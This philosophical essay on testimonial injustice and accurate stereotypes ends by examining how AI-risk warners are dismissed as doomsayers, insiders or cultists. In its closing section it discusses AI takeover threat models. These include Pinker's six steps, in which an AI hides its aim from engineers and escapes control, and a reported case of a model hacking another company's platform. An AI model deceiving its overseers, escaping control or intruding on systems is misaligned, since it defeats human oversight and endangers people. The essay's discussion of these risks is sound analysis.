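In the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood's fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf, has disappeared, and she correctly suspects his friend Tom Ripley of murdering him. Dickie's father, Herbert, badly wants to know what happened and is fond of Marge, but he dismisses her suspicion, saying, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts."

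Fricker treats Greenleaf's dismissal of Marge as a central case of testimonial injustice, in which a speaker suffers a credibility deficit because of the hearer's identity prejudice, a prejudice about a social group she belongs to. Greenleaf misses knowledge he needs, and he also wrongs Marge as a knower, someone able to tell others what she knows. Fricker allows that he may mean well and may not notice that he is using Marge's sex to silence her.

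Fricker does not think it is unjust to give a speaker too little credibility if prejudice plays no part. In one of her examples, an ethicist looks up an academic, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives little weight to his opinion on a question in ethics. In fact he is an ethicist employed by a medical department. Fricker thinks the first ethicist made an innocent mistake and did him no injustice, and that even a careless search would have been stupid rather than unjust.

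The account therefore depends on what prejudice is. According to Maitra's *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice* (2010), Fricker defines a prejudicial stereotype as a widely held, disparaging association that resists counter-evidence because the person who holds it has an ethically bad emotional stake in it. Fricker's example is Solomon, who grows up in an isolated community where he never meets a woman with a talent for abstract thought and the library is full of books by men. His belief that women can't think abstractly may be an honest mistake. If he leaves, meets women who are good at abstract thought and keeps his belief, he is probably prejudiced.

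Fricker also separates systematic injustices from incidental ones. In Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is on trial for raping a white girl. The evidence shows that her attacker led with his left hand, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but prejudice keeps the white jurors from believing him. The injustice is systematic because the same prejudice also disadvantages him in work, education, politics and the law. Referees at a science journal may be dogmatically opposed to a research method and so give too little credibility to anyone who uses it. Fricker counts this as an incidental testimonial injustice, since using the method does not expose researchers to other kinds of injustice. Philosophers of science suffer the same kind of injustice at a conference where most of the scientists think them out of touch. Incidental injustices can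 still ruin a person's life if they keep happening in the work that matters most to her.

### The honest car salesman

Fricker accepts that hearers need stereotypes to judge speakers quickly, and that a reliable one can be a proper guide. Maitra discusses three of Fricker's cases in which a reliable stereotype misleads the hearer. One speaker is very shy, so he avoids the hearer's eye and pauses as if inventing his story. Another is an honest used-car seller. The third, a habitual liar, truthfully shouts that the house is on fire. Fricker thinks people who ignore the liar clearly do nothing wrong, and that the other cases are similar enough to excuse those hearers too. She regards all three as cases of bad luck.

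Fricker's definition gives the same result. When a generalisation is accurate and the hearer has nothing better to go on, the evidence supports only the lower credibility, so the speaker suffers no credibility deficit. The hearer isn't prejudiced either if she would give up the generalisation on learning that it was false.

However, Maitra notes that even a true stereotype can be prejudicial on Fricker's account, because the person who holds it might have kept it whatever the evidence had shown. Such a person may still, by luck, give a speaker as much credibility as a fair-minded hearer would. Luzzi describes a related case, in which a hearer's prejudices cancel out and the speaker gets the credibility she is due. For example, a hearer who distrusts women but overrates the upper class might give the right amount of credibility to a woman with an upper-class accent. Luzzi counts the case as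 testimonial injustice, but it does not meet Fricker's definition, which requires a credibility deficit.

Maitra challenges the verdict on the shy speaker by changing who is listening. If he is telling a neighbour why he missed lunch, little depends on whether the neighbour believes him. But suppose a woman reports a rape to a police officer, who dismisses her because of her shifty manner without checking anything. The stereotype is as reliable as before, but the officer still seems to wrong her.

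Another of Maitra's examples is closer to Gendler's subject. Simon, who is white, lives in a segregated society whose schools teach black children little arithmetic. Arthur, who is black, has taught himself accounting and applies to Simon for a job. Simon doesn't believe that Arthur can do the work, because he relies on the accurate generalisation that black people in their society tend to know little arithmetic. Other employers are likely to react in the same way, so the generalisation puts Arthur at a disadvantage beyond this one job, much as a prejudice would.

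Invented figures can show where Simon may go wrong. Suppose that one black applicant in twenty could do the accounts, that all of those say so, and that half of the others say so too. When Arthur says he has the skills, the probability that he does is about 10%. If he then passed a short test that gave the right result 95% of the time, the probability would rise to 67%. Simon is right about the 10%, but he treats it as a reason not to find out more, although a test would take him an hour and the job may matter enormously to Arthur. The police officer makes a similar choice when he stops investigating. On this reading, the hearer may be blameless for having a low credence but acts unjustly in what he does with it.

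No hearer can investigate every speaker. Maitra imagines Zara, who has too many news articles to read and deletes one because its writer belongs to the Tea Party, an American conservative movement she knows little about. The writer is trustworthy on his subject. Zara may miss something worth knowing, and her habit of deleting such articles keeps her from seeing evidence against the stereotype. But Maitra thinks she does the writer no injustice, because she never owed him an accurate judgement. A juror does owe a witness an accurate judgement, and Greenleaf arguably owes one to a woman who is nearly family. Maitra adds that the difference may instead lie in how much each speaker has at stake.

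This is plausible for a single reader, but if millions of readers deleted the same writer's work for the same reason, he would lose his audience even though none of them owed him a hearing. Maitra's suggestion about stakes doesn't help either, because very little depends on any one reader.

### A woman in science

Puddifoot's *How Stereotypes Deceive Us* (2021) describes a case that seems to involve neither a false belief nor prejudice. In a society where fewer women than men have scientific expertise, someone may believe that this is so because it fits what he has seen. He may then take the opinion of a woman who works in science less seriously than he should. Puddifoot concludes that she suffers the same sort of harm as Marge, but that at least sometimes the harm doesn't come from prejudice and so isn't testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense.

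Puddifoot proposes to judge hearers by the whole range of dispositions they show in forming and using a stereotype. Smith (2025), in *Accurate Stereotypes and Testimonial Injustice*, worries that this would excuse hearers too easily, because the assessment might sometimes favour a hearer who ignored a credible speaker.

Smith's more convincing reply is that the generalisation isn't accurate where the hearer applies it. "Women lack scientific expertise" is true only as shorthand for a claim about all the women in a society, most of whom have no scientific training. Smith notes that it is also true of men, because few people of either sex are scientists. Suppose 4% of men and 1% of women in a country have scientific training. A stranger looking for a scientist would do better to ask a man. But nearly everyone doing research in a laboratory has the training, so the national figures are no evidence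 that the women there know less than the men. A colleague who doubts a woman's results on this basis has either used an irrelevant statistic or come to believe, falsely, that women who work in science lack expertise.

Smith also argues that prejudice can lie in where a person applies a stereotype, even if the stereotype responds to evidence. Two of Smith's examples use the true generalisation that men are more likely than women to attend football matches. Jonno, a journalist with fifteen minutes to collect quotes from fans after a Manchester City game, approaches a group of men outside a pub and passes over a group of women. He would gladly have quoted a woman who came up to him, and nobody is wronged. Elsie, wearing a City shirt, is in a pub with men who know she was at the match. They ignore her point about the referee, then take it up eagerly when a man repeats it. The generalisation helped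 Jonno guess who had been at the match, but the men in the pub already knew that Elsie had been there.

The men in the pub might simply have failed to think. Smith answers that where prejudice has made a disparaging generalisation true, a person who grew up in that society has very likely absorbed the prejudice too, though this is hard to prove in a given case. This answer is itself a generalisation about hearers, applied to individuals because of where they live. It may well be accurate, but anyone who thinks Elsie should have been judged on her own merits should hesitate to conclude from it that the men were prejudiced.

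Both replies depend on there being a mistake, so they don't apply when the generalisation is also true of the narrower group. A laboratory might have kept women away from its best equipment for years, so that its female scientists misread the instruments somewhat more often than the men. A colleague who trusts the women's readings a little less is using the right reference class. If he wrongs a woman who reads the instruments perfectly, it must be for some reason other than inaccuracy.

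### Identity and reliability

In *Epistemic Justice and the Principle of Total Evidence*, the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush (2020) objects that the usual definition of testimonial injustice consists mostly of epistemic faults, which cannot explain why the result is an injustice. On Roush's account, the wrong depends on whether a hearer judges a speaker by her reliability or by her identity. A hearer who uses a generalisation linking the two may commit an injustice even if the generalisation is true.

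This seems to bring back the conflict between ethics and accuracy. The principle of total evidence requires people to take all their evidence into account, which includes a true generalisation about a speaker's group. Roush argues, without relying on moral encroachment, that there is no conflict because the principle encourages just treatment of speakers. Roush (2023) describes a related project meant to explain how people can follow two principles of total evidence without wronging anyone.

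Using more evidence could help, because information about a speaker's own reliability tends to make her group irrelevant. Suppose every speaker is either an expert, who is right about yes-or-no questions 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. Experts make up 80% of one group and 50% of another. The table shows how likely a member of each group is to be right about the next question as a hearer learns more about her.

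| What the hearer knows about the speaker | Group with 80% experts | Group with 50% experts |
|---|---|---|
| Only her group | 82% | 70% |
| She was right on all 3 questions checked so far | 88% | 84% |
| She was right on all 10 questions checked so far | 90% | 90% |

After ten questions, the speaker's group makes no practical difference. A hearer who had the ten results and still marked her down for her group would be ignoring evidence, so he would be as clearly wrong under the principle of total evidence as under any principle of justice. The same reasoning applies to Elsie, and to the woman in the laboratory once her colleagues have seen her work.

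The top row is harder. A hearer who knows only the speaker's group and uses all his evidence will think a speaker from one group has an 82% chance of being right and a speaker from the other 70%. A principle that requires him to use the evidence he has doesn't require him to collect more. Like Agnes, he should find out more if he easily can, but that doesn't explain how a hearer with nothing else to go on could use all his evidence and avoid judging the speaker by her identity.

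The hearer might reply that he is judging the speaker's reliability and using her group only as a sign of it. To count that as judging by identity, an account like Roush's needs a way to distinguish between groups, since a hearer who trusts someone for being a professor of mathematics also relies on a group. One possible distinction is that people become professors partly by showing that they know some mathematics, while being a woman or a black person doesn't depend on showing anything. This handles the clearest examples but helps less with groups that people join by choice and for mixed reasons, such as a profession, a political movement or a school of thought.

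Crawford, in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, argues instead that the wrong lies in the hearer's inability to justify his prejudiced doubt to the speaker. Crawford is concerned with prejudice, but a similar test gives sensible results for true generalisations. The police officer could hardly justify himself to the woman reporting a rape by saying that people with her manner usually lie, when he could have made a few telephone calls before closing the case. A hearer who had to decide at once, with no other evidence, could tell the speaker so. She might accept that he had no better option, even if she was angry about the society that made the generalisation true.

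### Too much credibility for everyone else

Fricker holds that hearers should match credibility to the evidence. She also denies that giving a speaker too much credibility is normally an injustice, because it doesn't insult anyone as a knower and because credibility is not a limited good to be shared out. The exception is a speaker whose admirers have deferred to him for so long that he becomes arrogant and closed-minded.

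Lackey argues in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* that a hearer can match his judgement of a speaker to the evidence and still do her an injustice. For example, some male scientists judge their female colleagues to be reliable, as the evidence indicates, but because they are sexist, they always think themselves more reliable, without any evidence. So whenever a woman reports something they hadn't thought of or don't agree with, they don't believe her.

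People who overestimate their own reliability can give far too little weight to someone who disagrees with them, even when they judge that person's reliability correctly. Suppose a man and a woman are each right 80% of the time. They work independently on a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand, and they disagree. The man should think she has an even chance of being right. If he correctly puts her reliability at 80% but believes his own is 95%, he will give her only a 17% chance.

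Lackey describes the same problem when other people receive too much credibility. If a department gives its men more credibility than they deserve and its women exactly what they deserve, the women will lose most disagreements with the men. Lackey compares this to a government that owes every citizen a $10,000 tax break and gives black citizens that amount but white citizens $20,000. Gonzales Rose, in *A Critical Perspective on Testimonial Injustice*, argues that defendants from racial minorities suffer testimonial harm when prosecution witnesses receive too much credibility because of their identity.

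Experts can also receive too much credibility. Lackey discusses the American prosecutions for shaken baby syndrome, in which doctors testified that bleeding around the brain, bleeding in the retina and brain swelling could together have only one cause. In 1996 a jury convicted a carer, Audrey Edmunds, solely on such evidence, although nobody had seen her harm the baby and there were no other signs of injury. From 2001, research showed that illness or infection could produce the same three symptoms. Lackey objects that the doctors' word outweighed any amount of contrary evidence because they were experts. This case is harder than that of the sexist scientists, because jurors before 2001 had good reason to think that doctors knew more about brain injuries than jurors did, and it isn't obvious how they could have known that the doctors were overconfident.

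Lackey and Fricker disagree about whether credibility is limited. Two people who tell a traveller different things about a restaurant's opening hours can both be credible, since one may just be mistaken. But if a woman says a man raped her and he says she consented on several occasions, one of them is almost certainly lying, and believing either means disbelieving the other. Lackey gives the example of Lara McLeod, who told police that her sister's fiancé had raped her. They accepted his account, arrested her for making a false report and charged her sister with obstructing justice. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The chief of police admitted mistakes but defended his officers' caution by saying women do lie about rape.

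That generalisation is true in the sense that some women do. But it is useless unless the police know how often they do, and also ask how often guilty men deny rape, which must be very often. The police considered that the accuser might be lying and apparently forgot that the accused might be too.

Lackey also objects that a hearer may lack evidence through his own fault. A man who never reads his female colleagues' work and avoids talking to them can have a low opinion of them that matches the little evidence he has. Lackey therefore proposes a wider norm, which requires hearers to match the credibility they give everyone relevant to the conversation, including themselves, to the evidence they have and the evidence they should have. This norm deals well with Simon, who should have tested Arthur. It is less informative about Zara, because her case raises the question of which evidence a busy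 person ought to have, and the norm does not specify this.

### Generalisations that hearers make true

After Greenleaf and the police have dismissed Marge several times, she contradicts herself, clings to her intuitions and loses control of her emotions, so she begins to look like the hysterical woman they took her for. Fricker says Greenleaf's first judgement was still unjustified, because the evidence did not support it when he made it. By the end, however, a newcomer might reasonably find Marge hard to believe.

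de Bruin (2025), in *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice*, argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to credibility deficits that become accurate in this way. (De Bruin uses "deficit" for any lowered credibility, whether or not the evidence supports it.) A familiar model is the bank run. If enough people believe a false rumour that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their savings and it fails.

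Economists have described a similar process in hiring. Employers who can't observe training directly and assume that black workers train less demand stronger proof of skill from black applicants. In an example with invented numbers, a trained worker passes an employer's test 60% of the time and an untrained one 20% of the time. White applicants must pass once, so training raises their chance of being hired by 40 percentage points. Black applicants must pass twice, which a trained worker does 36% of the time and an untrained one 4%, so training raises their chance by only 32 points. If the job is worth $10,000, training is worth $4,000 to a white worker and $3,200 to a black one. Workers whose training would cost $3,500 will pay for it only if they are white. The employers' assumption was groundless at first, but it becomes true once workers respond to it, because fewer black workers train.

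de Bruin also cites a 2017 field study of cashiers in a French supermarket chain by Glover and colleagues. Cashiers of North African or sub-Saharan origin scanned items more slowly, and took longer between customers, when they worked under managers who were biased against them. The researchers concluded that stereotype threat probably wasn't the main reason. The biased managers seemed to avoid these cashiers, and so supervised them less. Under unbiased managers the minority cashiers did better than the others, probably because the chain had held them to a higher standard when hiring. Averaged over all managers, the two groups performed equally well, which could easily persuade the people doing the hiring that the higher standard was necessary.

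The study measured how fast people scanned groceries, which is not testimony. De Bruin replies that skill is a kind of knowledge, and that dismissing a female plasterer's ability is as much an epistemic injustice as dismissing a female mathematician's. That may be so, but working speed is still weak evidence about whether speakers become less reliable because hearers doubt them. The fictional case of Marge shows only that this could happen.

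de Bruin concedes that someone who accurately gives a speaker less credibility does not wrong her as a knower, even if earlier distrust caused her unreliability. Someone asked to weigh medical advice from a random stranger may likewise assume that the stranger isn't a doctor, and commits no injustice if he turns out to be one. De Bruin places the damage elsewhere, mainly in what happens to people's confidence in their own knowledge and to their sense that they have anything to contribute. Because their confidence falls along with their ability, the two still match and nobody notices that anything is wrong.

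The concession seems right about a newcomer who only observes the difference, but it is too generous to the biased manager, who causes the pattern he relies on. His figures are accurate only while he keeps causing it. The cashiers would work faster under a different manager, so if he takes the statistic to show what they can do, he projects it too far, in Munton's terms.

Self-fulfilling generalisations also complicate the claim that ignoring a true base rate makes people less accurate. An employer who started giving black and white applicants the same test would, for a time, hire more untrained black workers than before. If other employers did the same, training would become equally worthwhile for both groups, and the difference that made the base rate informative would shrink. One employer acting alone would bear the cost of the untrained hires without changing workers' incentives much.

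### The lifeguard

In most of these cases the speaker suffers more than the hearer. De Bruin discusses an exception from a 2012 paper by the philosopher Wanderer. A black lifeguard warns a white swimmer about a dangerous shark in the water. She disbelieves him because he is black, stays in the water, and is killed by the shark.

In Wanderer's description, how far she believed the lifeguard depended on how plausible his warning was, given everything else she believed, and on how trustworthy she took him to be. Only her judgement of his trustworthiness need involve prejudice. If she had doubted any lifeguard's warning because nobody had ever seen a shark on that coast, she might still have died without having wronged him.

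It is puzzling that she lets prejudice decide a matter of life and death. De Bruin suggests that the explanation is motivated cognition, which means believing something because it fits one's outlook or serves some purpose other than finding the truth. Her distrust of what black people say fits her racism, and over the years it has become a habit she applies without thinking. De Bruin expects such cases to be fairly rare, because the habit can do so much harm to the person who has it.

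A true generalisation would not have given the swimmer a much better excuse for ignoring the lifeguard. Suppose a dangerous shark comes near the beach one day in a thousand, and the lifeguard always warns of it but also raises a false alarm on one in a hundred of the days without a shark. His warning raises the probability of a shark from 0.1% to about 9%. Suppose the swimmer also knows, correctly, that black lifeguards in the area have had worse training and raise false alarms five times as often, and she knows nothing else about this one. The probability after his warning is then about 2%. Her lower estimate is accurate, but a shark is still twenty times as likely as before he called out, and getting out of the water would take her a few minutes.

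The lifeguard loses little in practical terms. On Fricker's account he still suffers an injustice, because the swimmer refused out of prejudice to treat him as someone who could know about the shark. She would have wronged him just as much if she had ignored him and then left the water unharmed because she was cold.

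## How and why are AI risk warners discounted as a class?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had earlier worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On X he accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and of "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI really do believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the post had more than 100 million views within days.

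Many people took him seriously, including Senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell". Others discounted what he said because of a group they put him in. Critics mostly put people who warn about AI risk into three groups: doomsayers, whose predictions have failed before; people inside AI companies; and a subculture of "doomers" or rationalists. Some of these critics doubt the warners' competence, and some doubt their sincerity. Many also dispute the claim itself, which they could do without mentioning who makes it.

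### What Coxon was in a position to know

Coxon made one claim about his colleagues' beliefs and another about the future of humanity. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects the claim about extinction. But he thinks Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies commonly think, because Coxon had spent about three years there.

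Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI systems under control, soon wrote that Coxon was right on that point and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. Unless they were lying, their statements are direct evidence of what some researchers believe, but weaker evidence that the belief is true, because people who work together may have learned it from the same arguments or from one another.

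Several people attacked Coxon personally. Marcus reports that some, apparently on the political right, spread false statements about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had started such a frenzied debate. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people treated Hubinger's support for Coxon as either a blunder or "fear marketing" shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

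| Label | Who used it | What it puts in doubt | Evidence about Coxon himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Junior" or "entry-level" | Ball, and people whom Marcus criticises | Competence | Over two years on a technical team at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic |
| "Democratic operative" | People whom Marcus criticises | Sincerity | None that supports the label, in Marcus's view |
| Marketing | Commentators whom Axios describes, about Hubinger | Sincerity | He had resigned and was accusing the companies |
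| "Doomer" | Marcus | Competence | He had not yet set out his argument in detail |

The first label, that Coxon is junior, would matter more if the warning depended on him. A hearer who ignores him for that reason still has to decide what to make of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Lichtenberg lists several other departures and statements before Coxon's, including a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support ways of pacing AI development.

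The last label shows how hard it is to judge a person without considering their group. Marcus defends Coxon's character and experience, then calls him a "card-carrying member" of the doomer party. Since Coxon hadn't made his argument explicit, Marcus presumes it resembles what he considers the weak argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Marcus may be right, but he is inferring Coxon's reasoning from the group he has put him in.

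CNN did ask Coxon how AI could lead to extinction. He pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had hacked into another company's platform. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, objects that he could have made up that story himself, without any inside knowledge. This criticizes what Coxon actually said, and it makes him somewhat less credible on extinction risk, though a television interview is a poor place to explain a long argument. It doesn't make his account of what his colleagues believe less reliable.

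### Doomsayers

The argument from failed predictions is strongest when it includes a reason why people would keep making them. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) notes that people have expected many technological apocalypses and that the ideas spread in similar ways. Both observations suggest a common pattern that has little to do with whether any particular scenario is plausible. If people in a technological society would predict disaster whether or not one was coming, another prediction would be very weak evidence of disaster, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

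*The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (M. F. Robbins, 2026) goes back much further, to the Viking attacks on England. In 1014, after the king had fled to Normandy, Archbishop Wulfstan of York preached that the world was nearing its end. The comparison questions a warner's competence rather than sincerity, and in particular whether frightened people can tell a bad period from the end of the world.

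A medieval archbishop may not belong in the same reference class as a software researcher, and Palladium's article acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately. A narrower class containing only AI doomers avoids that comparison. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks the doomers' own forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception".

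American officials made a similar charge in 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and disappointed many users. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, declared that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

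The warners answered in interviews, which the journalist Garrison Lovely introduces in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that their case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that AGI would matter enormously even if it might take 30 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, called the officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest", questioning the officials' competence and sincerity in turn.

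Russell's reply is fair but incomplete. A forecaster who gives a date and misses it deserves less trust about dates, but the miss is weak evidence about whether the technology would be dangerous when it arrived. Still, many warners did say it would arrive soon, and part of the urgency they wanted governments to feel depended on that prediction. Having used the dates to argue for action, they can't dismiss them as incidental when they turn out wrong.

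The officials also judged the matter very early, and one disappointing product was poor evidence about where AI would be a year later. Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) mentions that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

Some critics make almost the opposite complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for critics to answer, and in their title they accuse its members of telling stories that nothing could disprove. A prediction cannot be both unfalsifiable and already false, but the two complaints may concern different predictions. People can check whether AGI arrived by a given year, but they can't check whether it kills everyone until it is too late to matter. A warner's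 record on the first kind of prediction would be some reason to trust or distrust them on the second.

### People inside AI companies

Critics accuse insiders either of exaggerating the danger because they profit from it or of being sincere but bad judges of it.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the first accusation against executives. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making. He recalls that tobacco executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence about smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives have instead drawn attention to speculative future dangers, which makes the harms their products already do look small and suggests that only they can control what they have made.

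Kayser-Bril's best evidence comes from comparing what people said about AI risk with what they did. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives urged the industry to pause development of new language models, but according to Kayser-Bril none of them did so. At the time, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the language of existential risk and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this in secret. He thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

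This argument is more serious than pointing out that executives have an interest. But someone who sincerely feared AI might also keep building it if he thought that stopping alone would only let a rival get there first. Kayser-Bril also says that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He uses this to show how strange the AI industry's behaviour is, but others might conclude that companies rarely exaggerate the dangers of their own products, and so believe the executives more.

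The accusation fits Coxon badly. He had quit his job, and he wrote in his post that the fears were not "a marketing stunt". He also said that senior people who express fear in private use milder words with the press to sound sensible. If that is true, the public hears less alarm than there is inside the companies, because some insiders expect to be discounted if they say how afraid they are. The accusation is harder to dismiss in the case of Hubinger, who still worked for Anthropic, which hoped for a valuation of up to $2 trillion. But Axios points out that Hinton, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been giving similar estimates for years, so the sale of shares can't be the whole explanation.

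Ball makes the second accusation. He says he thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but his September article ran under the line that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more" and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Ball asks how Hubinger arrived at 10% and suspects that the figure has no basis. He adds that drug developers are astonished when Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts that AI could end all disease in about a decade, and that Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness dismay cognitive scientists.

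These examples assume that knowing how to build a system is different from knowing what it will do to the world. Marcus agrees, and complains that doomers imagine a war between people and machines while knowing nothing about how wars work. Ball could add that people who expect AI to amount to little are unlikely to join the companies, so employees' agreement that it will be immensely powerful partly reflects who applied.

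Ball's argument, if applied consistently, would equally lower the credibility of insiders who say that AI is safe. He more or less accepts this, since he criticises Hassabis as well as Coxon. But if the people who build AI don't know whether it will kill anyone, that is no reason to think that it won't.

Ball wants partly to reduce credibility that he thinks insiders never earned. He complained in October that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best, and he quoted the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. Sanders had told the BBC that anyone who ignored these experts would have to be a "moron". Because Coxon had worked at two leading AI companies, some hearers trusted him more and others trusted him less.

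Ball also reports that Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, worries that talk of extinction may create a smokescreen for real dangers such as fraud and deepfakes, whether or not anyone intends it. Marcus believes that each new alarm brings the companies billions more from investors. Both may be right about the effects of warning people. Those effects are reasons to talk about extinction differently or less often, but not to disbelieve the warnings, since a warning can be distracting and profitable to the wrong people and still be true.

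### A subculture

Many AI risk warners have ties to the rationalists, a largely online community that tries to improve human reasoning, or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *The cult of AI armageddon*, published about a week after Coxon resigned, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) uses these ties to question the warners' honesty. She describes a growing suspicion that the whole alarm is psychological manipulation. She says effective altruists believe they are saving the world and follow a broadly utilitarian code that permits an occasional lie for the greater good. She also mentions that Anthropic received millions from wealthy supporters of the movement.

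Someone who thought a lie might save humanity would have a strong motive to tell it. But most moral codes permit a lie to save a life, so effective altruists' moral code alone doesn't distinguish them from other people. To support the charge, a critic would need evidence that they lie more often than others, or that they have lied about AI risk. Applying the charge to a particular warner takes a further step, because a company's funding sources are weak evidence about an employee's honesty, and weaker still when he resigns and denounces the company.

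Alex Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, attributes the subculture's loss of credibility to its manner. He doesn't judge whether the researchers' predictions are true, and he accepts that they are sincere, but he wonders why they have such trouble convincing others of that. He says they belong to a community that prizes measured thought, so they discuss the death of everyone in charts and careful qualifications. Hubinger's post read to him like a fun piece of trivia. Wennerberg says that he and most people would be frantic if they thought extinction next year was a real possibility.

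But people can also discount warners who show more emotion. Wennerberg contrasts the researchers with members of the protest group Stop AI, some of whom have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. He writes that nobody could accuse these protesters of pretending, but one could accuse them of being mad. Warners therefore risk seeming insincere if they are calm and incompetent if they are frantic. A person's manner is some evidence of what they believe, but it misleads listeners when the person's community has taught them to express fear in an unusual way, much as it does with Fricker's shy speaker.

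Hearers can also reject the extinction story because of its genre. Wennerberg cites the technology critic Paris Marx, who calls it a "science fictional storyline" that promotes the companies' products. Marx is objecting both that the claim comes from fiction and that the people who repeat it are advertising.

### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, argued about AI for much of the autumn of 2026, including about whether Pinker's criticisms were personal. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, and that they can't be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, replied that he had never called Alexander names. He stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are preposterous,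 but said that attacking an idea differs from attacking a person.

Pinker had not always separated criticism of people's reasoning from mention of the groups they belong to. In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people worried about AI share a bad habit, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit is to start from a few assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning, adding more dubious assumptions along the way. Readers can check that criticism against the arguments themselves. Membership, however, is not evidence about whether an argument is sound, so the aside invites readers to discount the arguments because of the groups these people belong to.

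Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a long essay from November, mainly addresses the claim rather than the people who make it. It discusses them most in an early part, which places *AI 2027* in a genre of writing about global destruction and collects the genre's more lurid examples. In one, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. In another, microscopic machines spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and attack at a set time. A reader who finds these stories absurd is likely to be sceptical of Alexander's estimate that the chance of extinction is between one in five and one in three. But Alexander is responsible only for *AI 2027*, the scenario he helped to write. Any detailed story is also less probable than the general claim it illustrates, because the same thing might happen in other ways.

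Pinker adds that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, and that 2027 was only six weeks away, which hints at another failed prediction. But in the passage he quotes from the scenario, the AI does not kill everyone until mid-2030.

The essay then turns to probability. Pinker lists six things that must all happen before AI could exterminate humanity:

- someone builds a superhuman AI capable of inventing the necessary weapons;
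- it acquires the goal of killing everyone;
- it hides this from its engineers and escapes their control;
- it obtains the physical means to kill over eight billion people;
- it overcomes resistance from governments, armies, other AI systems and everyone who wants to live;
- it carries out the whole plan without a serious mistake.

For the total to reach 30%, each of the six steps would need a probability of about 82% (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30), which Pinker finds incredible. The arithmetic is right, but each figure is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have already happened, which can be much higher than it would be otherwise. An AI that had fooled its makers and obtained weapons capable of killing billions would presumably have a good chance of overcoming resistance. Giving the first step an even chance and each of the others 90% also produces a total of about 30%. Those figures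 may be far too high, but Pinker and Alexander can argue about that without discussing what sort of person believes them.

Later parts of the essay mostly continue in this way, judging by Hollis Robbins's satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). Pinker argues that intelligence is a mechanism for solving particular problems and that AI will keep depending on chips and electricity that people supply. He also calls the warners' probabilities "moods with decimal points", which partly accuses them of incompetence, though the criticism would apply to such numbers no matter who stated them.

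Other critics also focus on the claim. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compared each step from an intelligence explosion to lethal AI with the record of 2023 to 2025, and found no sustained self-improvement, no AI with strategic awareness of its own and no dangerous fault that people could not correct. That record ends before the hacking incident of 2026, but an argument of this kind can be revised in light of new evidence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the premise that superintelligence is coming and blames the remaining dangers on the eccentric methods of a few companies.

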